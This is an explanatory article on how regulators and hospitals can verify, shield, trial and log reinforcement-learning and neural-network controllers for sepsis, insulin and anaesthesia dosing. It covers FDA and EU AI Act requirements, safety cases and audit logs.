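Gross used the program COOL-MC to check policies on ICU-Sepsis, a public benchmark based on about 17,000 patients in MIMIC-III. The benchmark follows the AI Clinician's data preparation and has 717 states, including a starting state that Gross added. Each clinical state describes a group of similar patients by their averages on 47 measurements. The paper is a single-author preprint, and Gross warns that results from the benchmark shouldn't guide medical practice.

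He first calculated the lowest and highest probability of several events across all possible policies. In the table, "severe organ failure" means a SOFA score in the top quarter, and "high lactate" means a lactate level in the top quarter.

| Event in the model | Lowest probability | Highest probability |
|---|---|---|
| Survival | 63.3% | 87.5% |
| Survival without ever having severe organ failure | 29.9% | 46.7% |
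| Severe organ failure and high lactate at the same time | 20.5% | 41.5% |

Such limits can expose errors in other evaluations. If a developer claims a policy achieves 95% survival in this model, the claim must be wrong.

The 87.5% figure may be too optimistic for real patients. Komorowski and colleagues reported 22.5% mortality under doctors' treatment in their version of these records, so the model implies that ideal dosing would cut deaths by more than 40%. Some of that gain could come from confounding, and some from chance results for rarely used doses, because the model allows all 25 dose combinations in every state. That makes about 17,900 state-dose pairs, and the records must contain very little evidence about some of them.

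Gross then trained a neural network to copy the model's best policy and refined it with RL. The network also achieved 87.51% survival, the highest possible in the model. It recommended neither fluids nor a vasopressor in 32.4% of states. Under its policy, about 54% of patients would at some point receive the highest fluid dose without a vasopressor, and about 10% would receive the highest dose of both.

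This kind of calculation could have helped in the dispute over the AI Clinician. Jeter and colleagues showed one patient for whom their policy withheld both drugs despite low blood pressure. With model checking, they could have calculated how often the policy would do this across all patients in the model.

To find out what the network relied on, Gross removed one input at a time and recalculated survival. Survival dropped most when he removed the amount of fluid given over four hours. When he shuffled the inputs instead, the same one ranked as most important in 93.4% of states. Gross concludes that the policy may mostly continue or adjust the previous dose instead of responding to the patient's condition. It could then fail for patients whose earlier treatment doesn't match their current needs, and the perfect survival score doesn't show this risk.

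The result has other possible explanations. Gross describes the input as fluid from the previous four hours, but these records are usually prepared so that it is the fluid clinicians gave in the current step. The network also receives the same 47 numbers every time for a given state, so it may have learned to use the fluid volume, which can vary by thousands of millilitres, just to tell the states apart. An auditor could change only the fluid volume and see whether the recommended dose changes with it.

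The proof covers only the network's doses for each group's average measurements, which a real patient will almost never match exactly. The network could choose a different dose for a patient whose blood pressure is slightly lower than the group's average. COOL-MC can test the effect of small changes in the measurements, but Gross did not include that test in the study.

COOL-MC needs a fixed set of doses and a policy that uses only the current state, so it can't directly check a policy like Sun and Tang's, which carries forward a summary of the patient's history. It builds only the states a policy can reach, which is meant to make larger models manageable. Gross's policy could reach all 717 states, so this removed none of them, but it cut the number of transitions from 112,821 to 35,045.

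### Blocking doses and raising warnings

A *shield* is a program that checks each dose before the patient receives it. If the dose isn't permitted for the patient's state, the shield substitutes one that is. Suppose a hospital allows norepinephrine to rise by at most 0.10 micrograms per kilogram per minute at each step. If a patient is receiving 0.10 and the policy recommends 0.50, the shield would substitute 0.20.

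During training, Gross used a shield that permitted only the best doses according to the model. A hospital has no list of best doses, so its shield would have to block doses that clinicians agree are dangerous. Formula-based controllers can have similar limits. *Periodic zone-MPC with asymmetric costs for outpatient-ready safety of an artificial pancreas* (Gondhalekar, Dassau and Doyle, 2016) describes an insulin controller with hard dose limits that depend on the time of day.

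A shield's main advantage is that a doctor can read its rules and an engineer can prove that the system will never break them, even if the network behind it is unreadable. But a dose within the limits can still be wrong. A limit of one litre of fluid every four hours wouldn't stop a policy from giving half a litre to a patient with severe heart failure. It would also allow 12 litres over 48 hours, so the hospital would need a limit on the total as well. And if a badly fitting cuff gives a false blood pressure reading, the shield will apply the rule for the wrong state.

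Developers also have to choose the substitute dose carefully. Replacing a forbidden dose of norepinephrine with zero could make a patient's blood pressure collapse. A strict shield could block an unusual dose that a patient needs.

Other systems warn the clinician without changing the dose. Nanayakkara, Clermont and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying cardiovascular modelling with deep reinforcement learning for uncertainty aware control*, trained several sepsis networks on different random samples of patients. The program reports high uncertainty when the networks' estimates of a dose's value differ. Uncertainty rose as patients deteriorated, partly because the data contained few such patients. Doctors would therefore see the most warnings for the sickest patients, when they especially want advice.

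The networks can also agree and be wrong. They consistently recommended vasopressors for patients close to death, while clinicians gave these drugs only about 40% of the time on average, and much less often in the last 10 hours. The results were similar when Nanayakkara and colleagues required a set share of the networks to agree before recommending a vasopressor. They point out that the data didn't record when families and doctors had decided to stop life-sustaining treatment, and all the networks learned from the same data.

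A program can also warn when the predicted outcome is poor. *Safety-aware explainable deep reinforcement learning for nephrotoxic medication management in critical care* (2026) describes a system for antimicrobial drugs that can damage the kidneys. For each drug, it predicts the risk of eight outcomes, including death and the need for dialysis. It warns clinicians when a patient's condition passes a safety threshold and advises against drugs with high predicted risk.

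The system scored 0.923 for predicting dialysis, where guessing would score 0.5. Given one patient who needed dialysis and one who didn't, it assigns the first a higher risk about 92% of the time. But this doesn't show that another drug would prevent dialysis, since confounding by severity can affect these predictions too. If every option has a poor predicted outcome, the doctor learns from the warning that the patient is in danger but not what to give.

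### Comparing an insulin network with the program it copied

Nobody reviews each dose in a closed loop, so engineers have to find most problems before use. For insulin dosing, but not sepsis dosing, developers can check a network by comparing it with a controller that has already been tested in clinical trials.

Many artificial pancreas systems, which combine a glucose sensor with an insulin pump, use *model predictive control* (MPC). MPC uses equations to predict how glucose will respond to different sequences of insulin doses. It finds the best sequence, gives only the first dose, and repeats the calculation with the next glucose reading. These calculations can be too demanding for a small device, so *MPC-guided Imitation Learning of Neural Network Policies for the Artificial Pancreas* (Chen, Paoletti and colleagues, 2020) proposed training a neural network to copy the doses MPC computes.

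The insulin network copies a program that engineers already understand, whereas distillation makes a readable copy of a network. Engineers can check how well the insulin network copies the program without reading the network, by giving both millions of identical inputs and comparing the doses. These inputs can include rare situations that would be dangerous to create in a person.

Researchers at the University of Virginia tested such a network in people with type 1 diabetes. According to the trial protocol, *Adaptive Motif-Based Control (AMBC)* (2023), three earlier randomised trials had tested the original MPC controller. The University of Virginia's *Adding AI to Artificial Pancreas Enhances Efficiency, Study Finds* (2024) reports that 15 adults used each controller for 20 hours at a hotel while following their daily routines as closely as possible. Meals or activity that differed for even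 half a day could affect glucose, so the team randomised the order of the two controllers.

Glucose was in the target range 86% of the time with the network and 87% with the original controller. It was below 70 mg/dL about 2% of the time with each. When the two were given identical inputs, their insulin recommendations differed by an average of 0.031 units per hour. The network needed a sixth of the computation. *Artificial Pancreas and Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery*, a 2026 review, suggests that machine learning may be most useful in the near term for making proven methods more efficient rather than replacing them.

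The trial was too short to rule out rare errors. The participants used the network for about 300 hours in total. If it made a dangerous error once every 1,000 hours on average, there would be about a three-in-four chance of seeing no such error in a trial of that length. One person using the controller continuously would reach 1,000 hours in six weeks. The average difference in doses also doesn't show whether a few of the differences were large.

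A later evaluation used past data to compare AIDANET, an insulin system designed to work without the wearer announcing meals, with a version that uses a very small neural network. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*, a 2026 review, reports that 99% of the neural network version's small automatic doses were within 0.0317 units of the original algorithm's. The doses never differed when glucose was below 70 mg/dL, where extra insulin would be most dangerous.

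If the controller gives a dose every five minutes, or 288 a day, the remaining 1% is about three doses a day that could differ by more than 0.0317 units. An auditor would still want to know the largest difference and whether large differences occur in a row.

*Miniaturized Neural Networks for Deploying Fully Closed Loop Insulin Delivery Systems* (2025) describes a randomised crossover trial in which six adults used the new system for seven days and their usual treatment for another seven. According to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Safety and Feasibility Testing of a Smaller Network Version of AIDANET (MiniNET)*, participants were to spend about 36 hours in a hotel before using the system at home with remote monitoring.

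| | AIDANET with the small network | Usual treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Average glucose | 161.3 mg/dL | 168 mg/dL |
| Time between 70 and 180 mg/dL | 66.4% | 63.3% |
| Time below 70 mg/dL | 1.6% | 0.9% |

There were no serious adverse events, but six people are too few to tell whether any of these differences are real. The trial also compared whole systems, so only the comparison of doses on past data isolates the effect of the network. A larger test of AIDANET, with 40 participants using it at home, started in September 2025, and BiotechHunter's *AIDANET At Home Study* lists July 2026 as its planned completion date.

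A network that matches a reference controller is about as good as the reference, but it also repeats any mistakes the reference makes. Checking for a match is no longer enough once developers want the network to do better. The University of Virginia team hopes future versions will learn from thousands of users and adapt to the person wearing them. If an adapted network gives a different dose from the original controller, the difference could be an improvement or an error. Developers could still use the original controller as a partial shield, for example by never letting the network give more insulin than the original would when glucose is low.

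Another approach is to give the network a narrower task that people can check. *Enabling fully automated insulin delivery through meal detection and size estimation* (Mosquera-Lopez, Wilson and colleagues, 2023) reports a randomised trial of a system that uses a neural network to detect meals and deliver insulin for them. The system detected 83.3% of meals, after an average of 25.9 minutes, and 16.6% of its detections were false. An auditor can compare each detection with what the person ate. A false detection would call for insulin when there had been no meal, so the developers also need to know how much insulin it can trigger.

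### Learned controllers for anaesthesia

Anaesthesia also suits closed-loop control, because propofol acts quickly and a monitor can track its effect. The usual measure is the bispectral index, which the monitor calculates from electrical activity in the brain. It runs from 0 (no detectable activity) to 100 (normal wakefulness).

*Reinforcement Learning for Closed-Loop Propofol Anesthesia* (Moore, Pyeatt and colleagues, 2014) tested an RL controller in simulated patients and then in healthy volunteers. It reported more accurate and stable control than earlier studies had reported for other methods. Because the comparison was with earlier studies, differences in participants or conditions could explain some of the advantage. The paper called for more rigorous clinical studies.

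Surgery would be a harder test. An incision can suddenly make a patient less deeply unconscious, and the controller has to respond with a drug whose effect may take more than two minutes to appear. If it keeps adding propofol before the effect appears, it can give too much, and it can't remove the drug. Electrical signals from facial muscles can also raise the bispectral index, so a controller might increase the dose for a patient who is already deeply unconscious. A limit on the infusion rate would reduce the harm but wouldn't detect the false reading.

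Engineers can add delays, incisions and false readings to a simulation before anyone risks them in a patient. Much of the later work has stayed in simulation. *A Systematic Literature Review of Precision Anesthesia Through Machine Learning* (2025) lists three RL controllers for propofol, two of them from that year, all tested in simulation. *Multi-Agent Learning for Precise and Collaborative Control* (2026), whose keywords include "environment simulator", reports that its controller needed about half the total dose that human experts used. If the simulated patients respond more strongly to the drugs than real patients do, the same dose could leave a real patient awake.

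Some researchers have planned randomised trials with patients. Boston Intelligent Medical Research Center's *Reinforcement Learned Automatic Anesthesia System During Painless Gastrointestinal Endoscopy* describes a trial with 164 participants at five hospitals in China, with a start date of May 2025. An RL controller gives the anaesthetic ciprofol to one group, and anaesthetists give it to the other. The trial excludes people with obesity, heart disease, diabetes or sleep apnoea, so even a good result would provide little evidence about patients in whom a dosing error may be most dangerous.

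The hypothesis in the registry entry also seems to be the wrong way round. It is that anaesthesia by professionals is expected to be "not inferior" to anaesthesia by the AI, which would be true even if the AI did much worse. To support using the controller, the trial would have to show that the AI is not inferior to the professionals.

A smaller planned trial, Beijing Tsinghua Chang Gung Hospital's *AI-Assisted Blood Pressure Control During Anesthesia*, tests advice instead of a closed loop. Its 40 patients are to receive either standard care or care from an anaesthetist who sees RL recommendations for propofol and the painkiller remifentanil. The detailed description gives the main outcome as time with a bispectral index between 40 and 60, but the formal outcome list gives time with blood pressure in a target range. Propofol can lower blood pressure, so a controller could do well on one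 measure and badly on the other. The researchers need to choose the deciding measure before they see the data.

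## What do regulators and hospitals need to inspect before and during use?

Regulators ask the manufacturer about the program's inputs, training data, test results and hazards, but they don't require clinicians to be able to read a network's weights. What they ask for depends largely on what the program does and how urgent the decision is. The hospital then has to check that the program works with its own monitors, staff and patients, and keep records that let investigators reconstruct how a single dose was chosen.

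### The American test of independent review

In the United States, a program that only advises clinicians can sometimes avoid regulation as a medical device. A 2016 law, the 21st Century Cures Act, excludes some decision support software from the definition of a device. The current interpretation of that exclusion is in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). To qualify, software has to meet four criteria:

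1. It doesn't analyse medical images, signals or patterns of repeated measurements.
2. It works with ordinary medical information, such as symptoms and single test results.
3. It gives recommendations to a health professional without replacing or directing that person's judgement.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on it.

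Software that fails a criterion can still go on sale, but FDA generally regulates it as a device.

A sepsis dosing network would probably fail the first criterion. The FDA counts a single blood glucose result as medical information but readings from a continuous glucose monitor as a pattern. It also treats hourly oxygen and heart rate readings as a pattern when software uses them to detect a deteriorating patient. A network that updates its summary of the patient from repeated vital signs uses them in a very similar way.

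A program that recommends a single dose may also fail the third criterion. FDA accepts a list of options, even a ranked one, but not a specific treatment directive. It makes an exception if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. In sepsis, several doses are often reasonable, so a policy that lists acceptable doses would fit this criterion better than one that names a single dose.

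For the fourth criterion, FDA recommends that the developer disclose the intended users and patients, the inputs, the general method, the training data and the results of clinical studies. The program should also tell the clinician about missing or unexpected values for the patient. A developer could supply all of this for a deep policy without making its calculations readable. But FDA also expects some account of the individual recommendation. In one of its examples, software that suggests follow-up after a mammogram fails partly because doctors can't find out which key variables influenced its advice. A list of important measurements might meet that expectation, but it wouldn't show how they combine.

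FDA doesn't accept software for critical, time-sensitive decisions under the fourth criterion, however well the software explains its advice, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis for it. An urgent dosing program would therefore fail this criterion, and a sepsis alarm is a device for the same reason. The table compares a sepsis network with an example program that FDA says meets the first three criteria. That program suggests several intravenous fluids after a hospital patient's daily blood test.

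| Criterion | Sepsis network recommending one dose every four hours | Fluid options after a daily blood test |
|---|---|---|
| No signals or patterns | Probably fails, because it tracks repeated vital signs | Meets it |
| Ordinary medical information | Probably fails for the same reason | Meets it |
| Recommends without directing | Fails if several doses are reasonable | Meets it |
| Independent review | Fails, because the decision is urgent | Meets it if the developer discloses enough and the decision can wait |

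FDA used to consider urgency under both the third and fourth criteria. Faruq and Deoras (2026) explain in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* that it now counts only under the fourth. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that FDA still hasn't defined when a decision is time-critical, though the examples give some indication. Software that predicts future heart attacks and strokes can qualify for the exception, but it fails the fourth criterion if it predicts them for the next 24 hours. A vasopressor dose for the next four hours is more urgent than a 24-hour prediction.

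The FDA bases this rule on automation bias, which it believes gets worse when people have to act quickly. It cites one conference paper, from 2004, for this claim. Festor and colleagues ran a simulation in which doctors stopped 83% of unsafe sepsis recommendations, but it doesn't settle whether time pressure worsens the bias, because the doctors had about seven minutes per patient and were under no time pressure.

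Software can count as a medical device even if the rule it applies is fully readable. FDA's examples include software that calculates a mealtime insulin dose from carbohydrates, glucose and expected activity. FDA regulates it as a device because the user is a patient instead of a health professional, and because the decision is time-critical. Replacing a sepsis controller's neural network with a short decision tree would make the controller easier to review but wouldn't remove it from FDA's oversight.

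### What FDA asks of a closed loop

The exclusion for advice doesn't apply to a closed-loop controller, because the controller gives the dose itself. FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) covers systems that automatically adjust fluids or vasoactive drugs, such as norepinephrine, according to blood pressure. The guidance sets out what manufacturers should consider and submit before sale, but it is not legally binding.

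Manufacturers should analyse hazards that come from the patient, the equipment and the people using it. For a blood pressure controller, these could include:

- a patient who suddenly becomes more sensitive to norepinephrine, or who receives an anaesthetic that lowers blood pressure
- a sensor that drifts, or a pump that delivers less than the controller ordered
- a nurse who checks the patient less often because the controller has worked well all week.

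The manufacturer also has to plan a *fallback mode*, the state the device enters when it detects a fault. For a patient who depends on norepinephrine, continuing the last dose would be safer for a while than stopping the pump, unless that dose was wrong.

FDA lists a lack of transparency as a possible hazard and notes that a controller's design affects how it can be tested. An explicit model of the body helps engineers understand why the controller responds as it does. For a controller based on a decision table, FDA asks for the clinical evidence behind the rules. For a machine-learning controller, it asks the manufacturer to describe the model and its training, how it separated training data from test data, and how well the patients in the data represent those who will use the device. FDA gives no detailed rules for learned controllers and instead asks manufacturers to discuss their design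 and test plan with it.

One of FDA's warnings about decision tables applies equally to sepsis networks. If a study changed an infusion once an hour and the device changes it more often, the manufacturer must examine how the faster rate affects safety. A network trained on four-hour averages would face this problem in a closed loop. It would react to brief dips in blood pressure that the averages had smoothed out if it updated every minute, but it couldn't respond to a sudden bleed if it updated every four hours. Sun and Tang's policy would therefore need new training and testing before anyone connected it to a pump, even if its doses were sound as advice.

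### European rules on logs, oversight and explanation

Two European Union laws would apply to a sepsis dosing network. Under the Medical Device Regulation, software that informs treatment decisions is a medical device, and it belongs to the highest risk class if a wrong decision could cause death or irreversible harm. An outside body must assess such a device before it is sold. The AI Act classes AI in devices that need such an assessment as high-risk, so the network would be high-risk whether it advised a doctor or controlled a pump. The manufacturer can cover both laws with one assessment and one set of technical documents.

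Four parts of the AI Act bear on an audit:

| Subject | What the Act provides | A sepsis dosing network |
|---|---|---|
| Logging | The system must record events automatically | Could comply, since software can log any network's inputs and outputs |
| Information for users | Instructions must cover purpose, accuracy, known risks and how to interpret the output | Could comply if the developer has tested it properly |
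| Human oversight | Staff must be able to interpret the output, stay alert to automation bias, and override or stop the system | Harder to meet if the screen shows only a dose |
| Right to an explanation | People affected by certain decisions can ask what part the AI played | Generally not covered, because this right applies to a separate list of uses, such as credit and hiring |

The Act's right to an explanation does not cover systems that are high-risk only because they are medical devices, so it does not entitle a patient's family to an explanation of a dose set by such a system. The Act also sets few requirements for what a medical log must contain, although hospitals must keep the logs they control for at least six months.

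These high-risk duties won't apply to medical devices until August 2, 2028, though the device rules already do. The original date was August 2, 2027, but the Omnibus that amended the Act in 2026 postponed it by a year.

### From a list of hazards to a safety case

A regulator's approval doesn't tell a hospital whether the controller is safe on its own wards. Its safety engineers can start with the ways a dose could injure a patient and work back to the causes. This invented extract covers three hazards of a sepsis controller:

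| Hazard | Possible cause | Safeguard | Evidence to inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norepinephrine rises although pressure is adequate | A badly fitting cuff gives a low reading | A second reading before any large increase | Tests with false readings |
| Norepinephrine stops suddenly | The program restarts or loses its data | Hold the current dose and call the nurse | A rehearsal with the hospital's own pumps |
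| Too much fluid in severe heart failure | The network has no input for heart failure | Exclude these patients | A check that staff can identify them |

The safety case links each safeguard to its evidence and states what remains uncertain. An auditor can challenge any of these links without understanding the network. She might ask how the nurse would know that the program had stopped receiving data.

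In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) worked through part of this process for the AI Clinician. They defined four hazardous situations in sepsis treatment and counted hazardous decisions in past records. The AI Clinician made fewer than doctors did in three situations, with no clear difference in the fourth. They then changed the reward to discourage such decisions and trained a safer version. This is useful evidence for a safety case because it identifies specific errors. However, it covers only these four hazards, and doctors may have had unrecorded reasons for some decisions that looked hazardous.

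Zhao warns against relying on reward penalties to enforce limits that a policy must never break, because a large enough expected gain can outweigh the penalty. Suppose survival scores +100, death scores −100, and a forbidden dose subtracts 50 points. The network estimates 60% survival with an ordinary dose, which gives an expected score of 20. It estimates 100% survival with the forbidden dose because the only three patients who received it lived, which gives an expected score of 100 − 50 = 50. The network therefore chooses the forbidden dose unless a shield blocks it.

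### Stages of evidence

Zhao arranges the evidence for a healthcare policy in six stages. Later stages depend on the earlier ones but don't replace them.

| Stage | Question | What to ask about a sepsis controller |
|---|---|---|
| Formulation | Does the decision problem make clinical sense? | Are the dose ranges narrow enough to be useful? |
| Identification | Can the records support the comparison? | Do they show why doctors withheld fluid? |
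| Estimation | Does the policy appear to improve outcomes? | How large is the effective sample? |
| Stress testing | Does the result survive plausible changes? | Does it hold with another reward, or in another hospital? |
| Prospective study | Does it help in real use? | What happens when doctors see the advice? |
| Lifecycle | Does it keep working? | Who can withdraw it, and on what evidence? |

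One proposal is for every study to include an *evidence card* that lists the highest stage of evaluation the policy reached, the assumptions made, and the policies the developers rejected. A hospital could quickly see from the card whether a policy with a high estimated survival rate had ever run on live data.

*Silent running* comes between tests on past records and a trial. The program receives live data and stores its recommendations without showing them to anyone. Engineers can check whether laboratory results arrive on time, whether units match, and how often the program recommends an extreme dose. Because no one sees the advice, silent running can't show how doctors would respond to it or whether the doses would help.

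A longer silent run can rule out rarer errors. Suppose the program makes 12 recommendations for each of 400 patients and reviewers find no dangerous ones. If the 4,800 recommendations were independent, the hospital could be 95% confident that fewer than about 1 in 1,600 recommendations are dangerous. But errors often cluster in particular patients, so if the hospital counts patients instead, it can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 1 in 133 would receive a dangerous recommendation.

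### Overrides and updates

Once clinicians see the program's advice, patients' treatment depends on both the advice and how clinicians respond to it. Zhao therefore recommends recording how the program presented its advice, how long clinicians took to respond, and when they overrode it or called for help.

Override rates are hard to interpret on their own. If doctors rejected 30% of recommendations in January and 10% in June, the advice may have improved, or the doctors may have stopped checking it. To tell these apart, the hospital could ask independent specialists to review a random sample of accepted and rejected recommendations. If the specialists found as many poor doses in June as in January, the lower rate would suggest that doctors were checking less carefully. Doctors could also choose a reason for each override from a short list, such as "wrong reading" or "patient already overloaded",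 which would help engineers find faults without giving doctors much extra work.

Zhao also recommends tracking the controller's suggested doses, outcomes for different patient groups, and data quality. A large change in any of these should lead to a review, a return to the previous version, or a new study. The controller itself can cause such a change. If doctors follow its advice to start vasopressors early, more patients will reach states that were rare in the training records, and its estimates for those states may be poor.

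Before installing an update, engineers can run the old and new versions on the same stored cases. If the two agree on 9,700 of 10,000 decisions, clinicians can concentrate on the other 300, starting with the largest changes in dose. This comparison won't detect a fault that both versions share. The hospital also needs to repeat some tests when the software is unchanged but something it depends on changes, such as the laboratory's lactate analyser or the concentration of norepinephrine in the pump. The FDA asks manufacturers of closed-loop devices to have a process for spotting changes in parts and drugs that other companies supply.

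### What the log must hold

Suppose the patient with pneumonia dies after receiving norepinephrine at noon, and the family asks what happened. The hospital's ordinary records may not be enough. A nurse might have corrected the noon blood pressure from 60 to 75 an hour later, in which case the chart would no longer show the number the controller used. To reconstruct the dose, investigators would need the following:

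| Record | Why investigators need it |
|---|---|
| Every input as received, with its time, unit and source | Later corrections can hide what the controller used |
| Values the program filled in because a measurement was missing | An estimated lactate can look like a real one |
| The stored summary of the patient's history | The noon measurements alone won't reproduce the dose |
| The versions of the model, the data-preparation program and the settings | An update to any of them can change the dose |
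| All the available doses, with their Q-values and support | They show whether the choice was a near-tie or based on few patients |
| Limits applied, with the dose before and after | The network and the safety program may have disagreed |
| What the screen showed, including warnings and explanations | The clinician can't have acted on information that never appeared |
| The clinician's decision, its time and any reason given | It shows whether the clinician accepted, changed or rejected the advice |
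| The dose the pump delivered | An order can differ from what the patient received |

A closed-loop controller should also record its operating mode and any faults, because no clinician approved the dose.

Storing the data behind each recommendation takes little space. For a policy like Sun and Tang's, the inputs, history summary and Q-values come to 191 numbers. At eight bytes each, that is about 1.5 kilobytes per recommendation, or 18 kilobytes for 12 recommendations. Keeping every old version of the software working is harder, but investigators need the right version to rerun the decision.

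With this log, they could enter the corrected pressure of 75 and see whether the network still recommended norepinephrine. If it didn't, the false reading had caused the recommendation. They could then ask why nobody repeated the measurement. They couldn't determine from the log whether the patient would have survived if given fluid instead.

### Can a trial stand in for an explanation?

Some researchers think hospitals should give less weight to explanations and more to trials. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*, argued that current methods can't reliably explain individual decisions and that thorough validation is a better way to establish trust. Supporters of this view often compare AI with drugs. Doctors prescribed paracetamol for decades without knowing how it worked, because studies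 and experience had shown its effects.

The comparison is persuasive about benefit, because a randomised trial can show whether using the controller improves survival on average, which even a faithful explanation of a dose can't do. The trial's result also reflects what doctors do with the advice. FDA's rules for software used in urgent decisions are consistent with this, since a developer can't avoid device regulation by adding a better explanation.

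Unlike a paracetamol tablet, a learned controller may change from one year to the next. A trial designed to detect a fall in sepsis mortality from 22.5% to 20% would need about 4,200 patients in each group by the usual statistical standards. A hospital network couldn't repeat such a trial for every update, so someone would have to judge whether the new version was similar enough to the old one for the result to still apply. Patients and usual care also change, so the result may become outdated even if the software stays the same.

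A trial also provides little evidence about small groups. If 2% of those 8,400 patients had severe heart failure, each arm would include about 84 of them. The estimated difference in their mortality between the arms would have a margin of error of about 13 percentage points either way, so the controller could harm these patients while the overall result looked good. Clinicians who examined its doses for heart failure patients might notice the problem much sooner.

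An average result also can't settle a family's dispute over one dose. The family is right to expect a justification for that dose, just as a doctor has to justify giving even a well-tested drug to a particular patient at a particular dose. For the noon decision, the hospital would have to show that the inputs were correct, that the patient resembled those in the trial, and that the doctor had considered the fluid already in the lungs. It could show this with the log, the trial report and the doctor's notes, without a list of the network's most important measurements.
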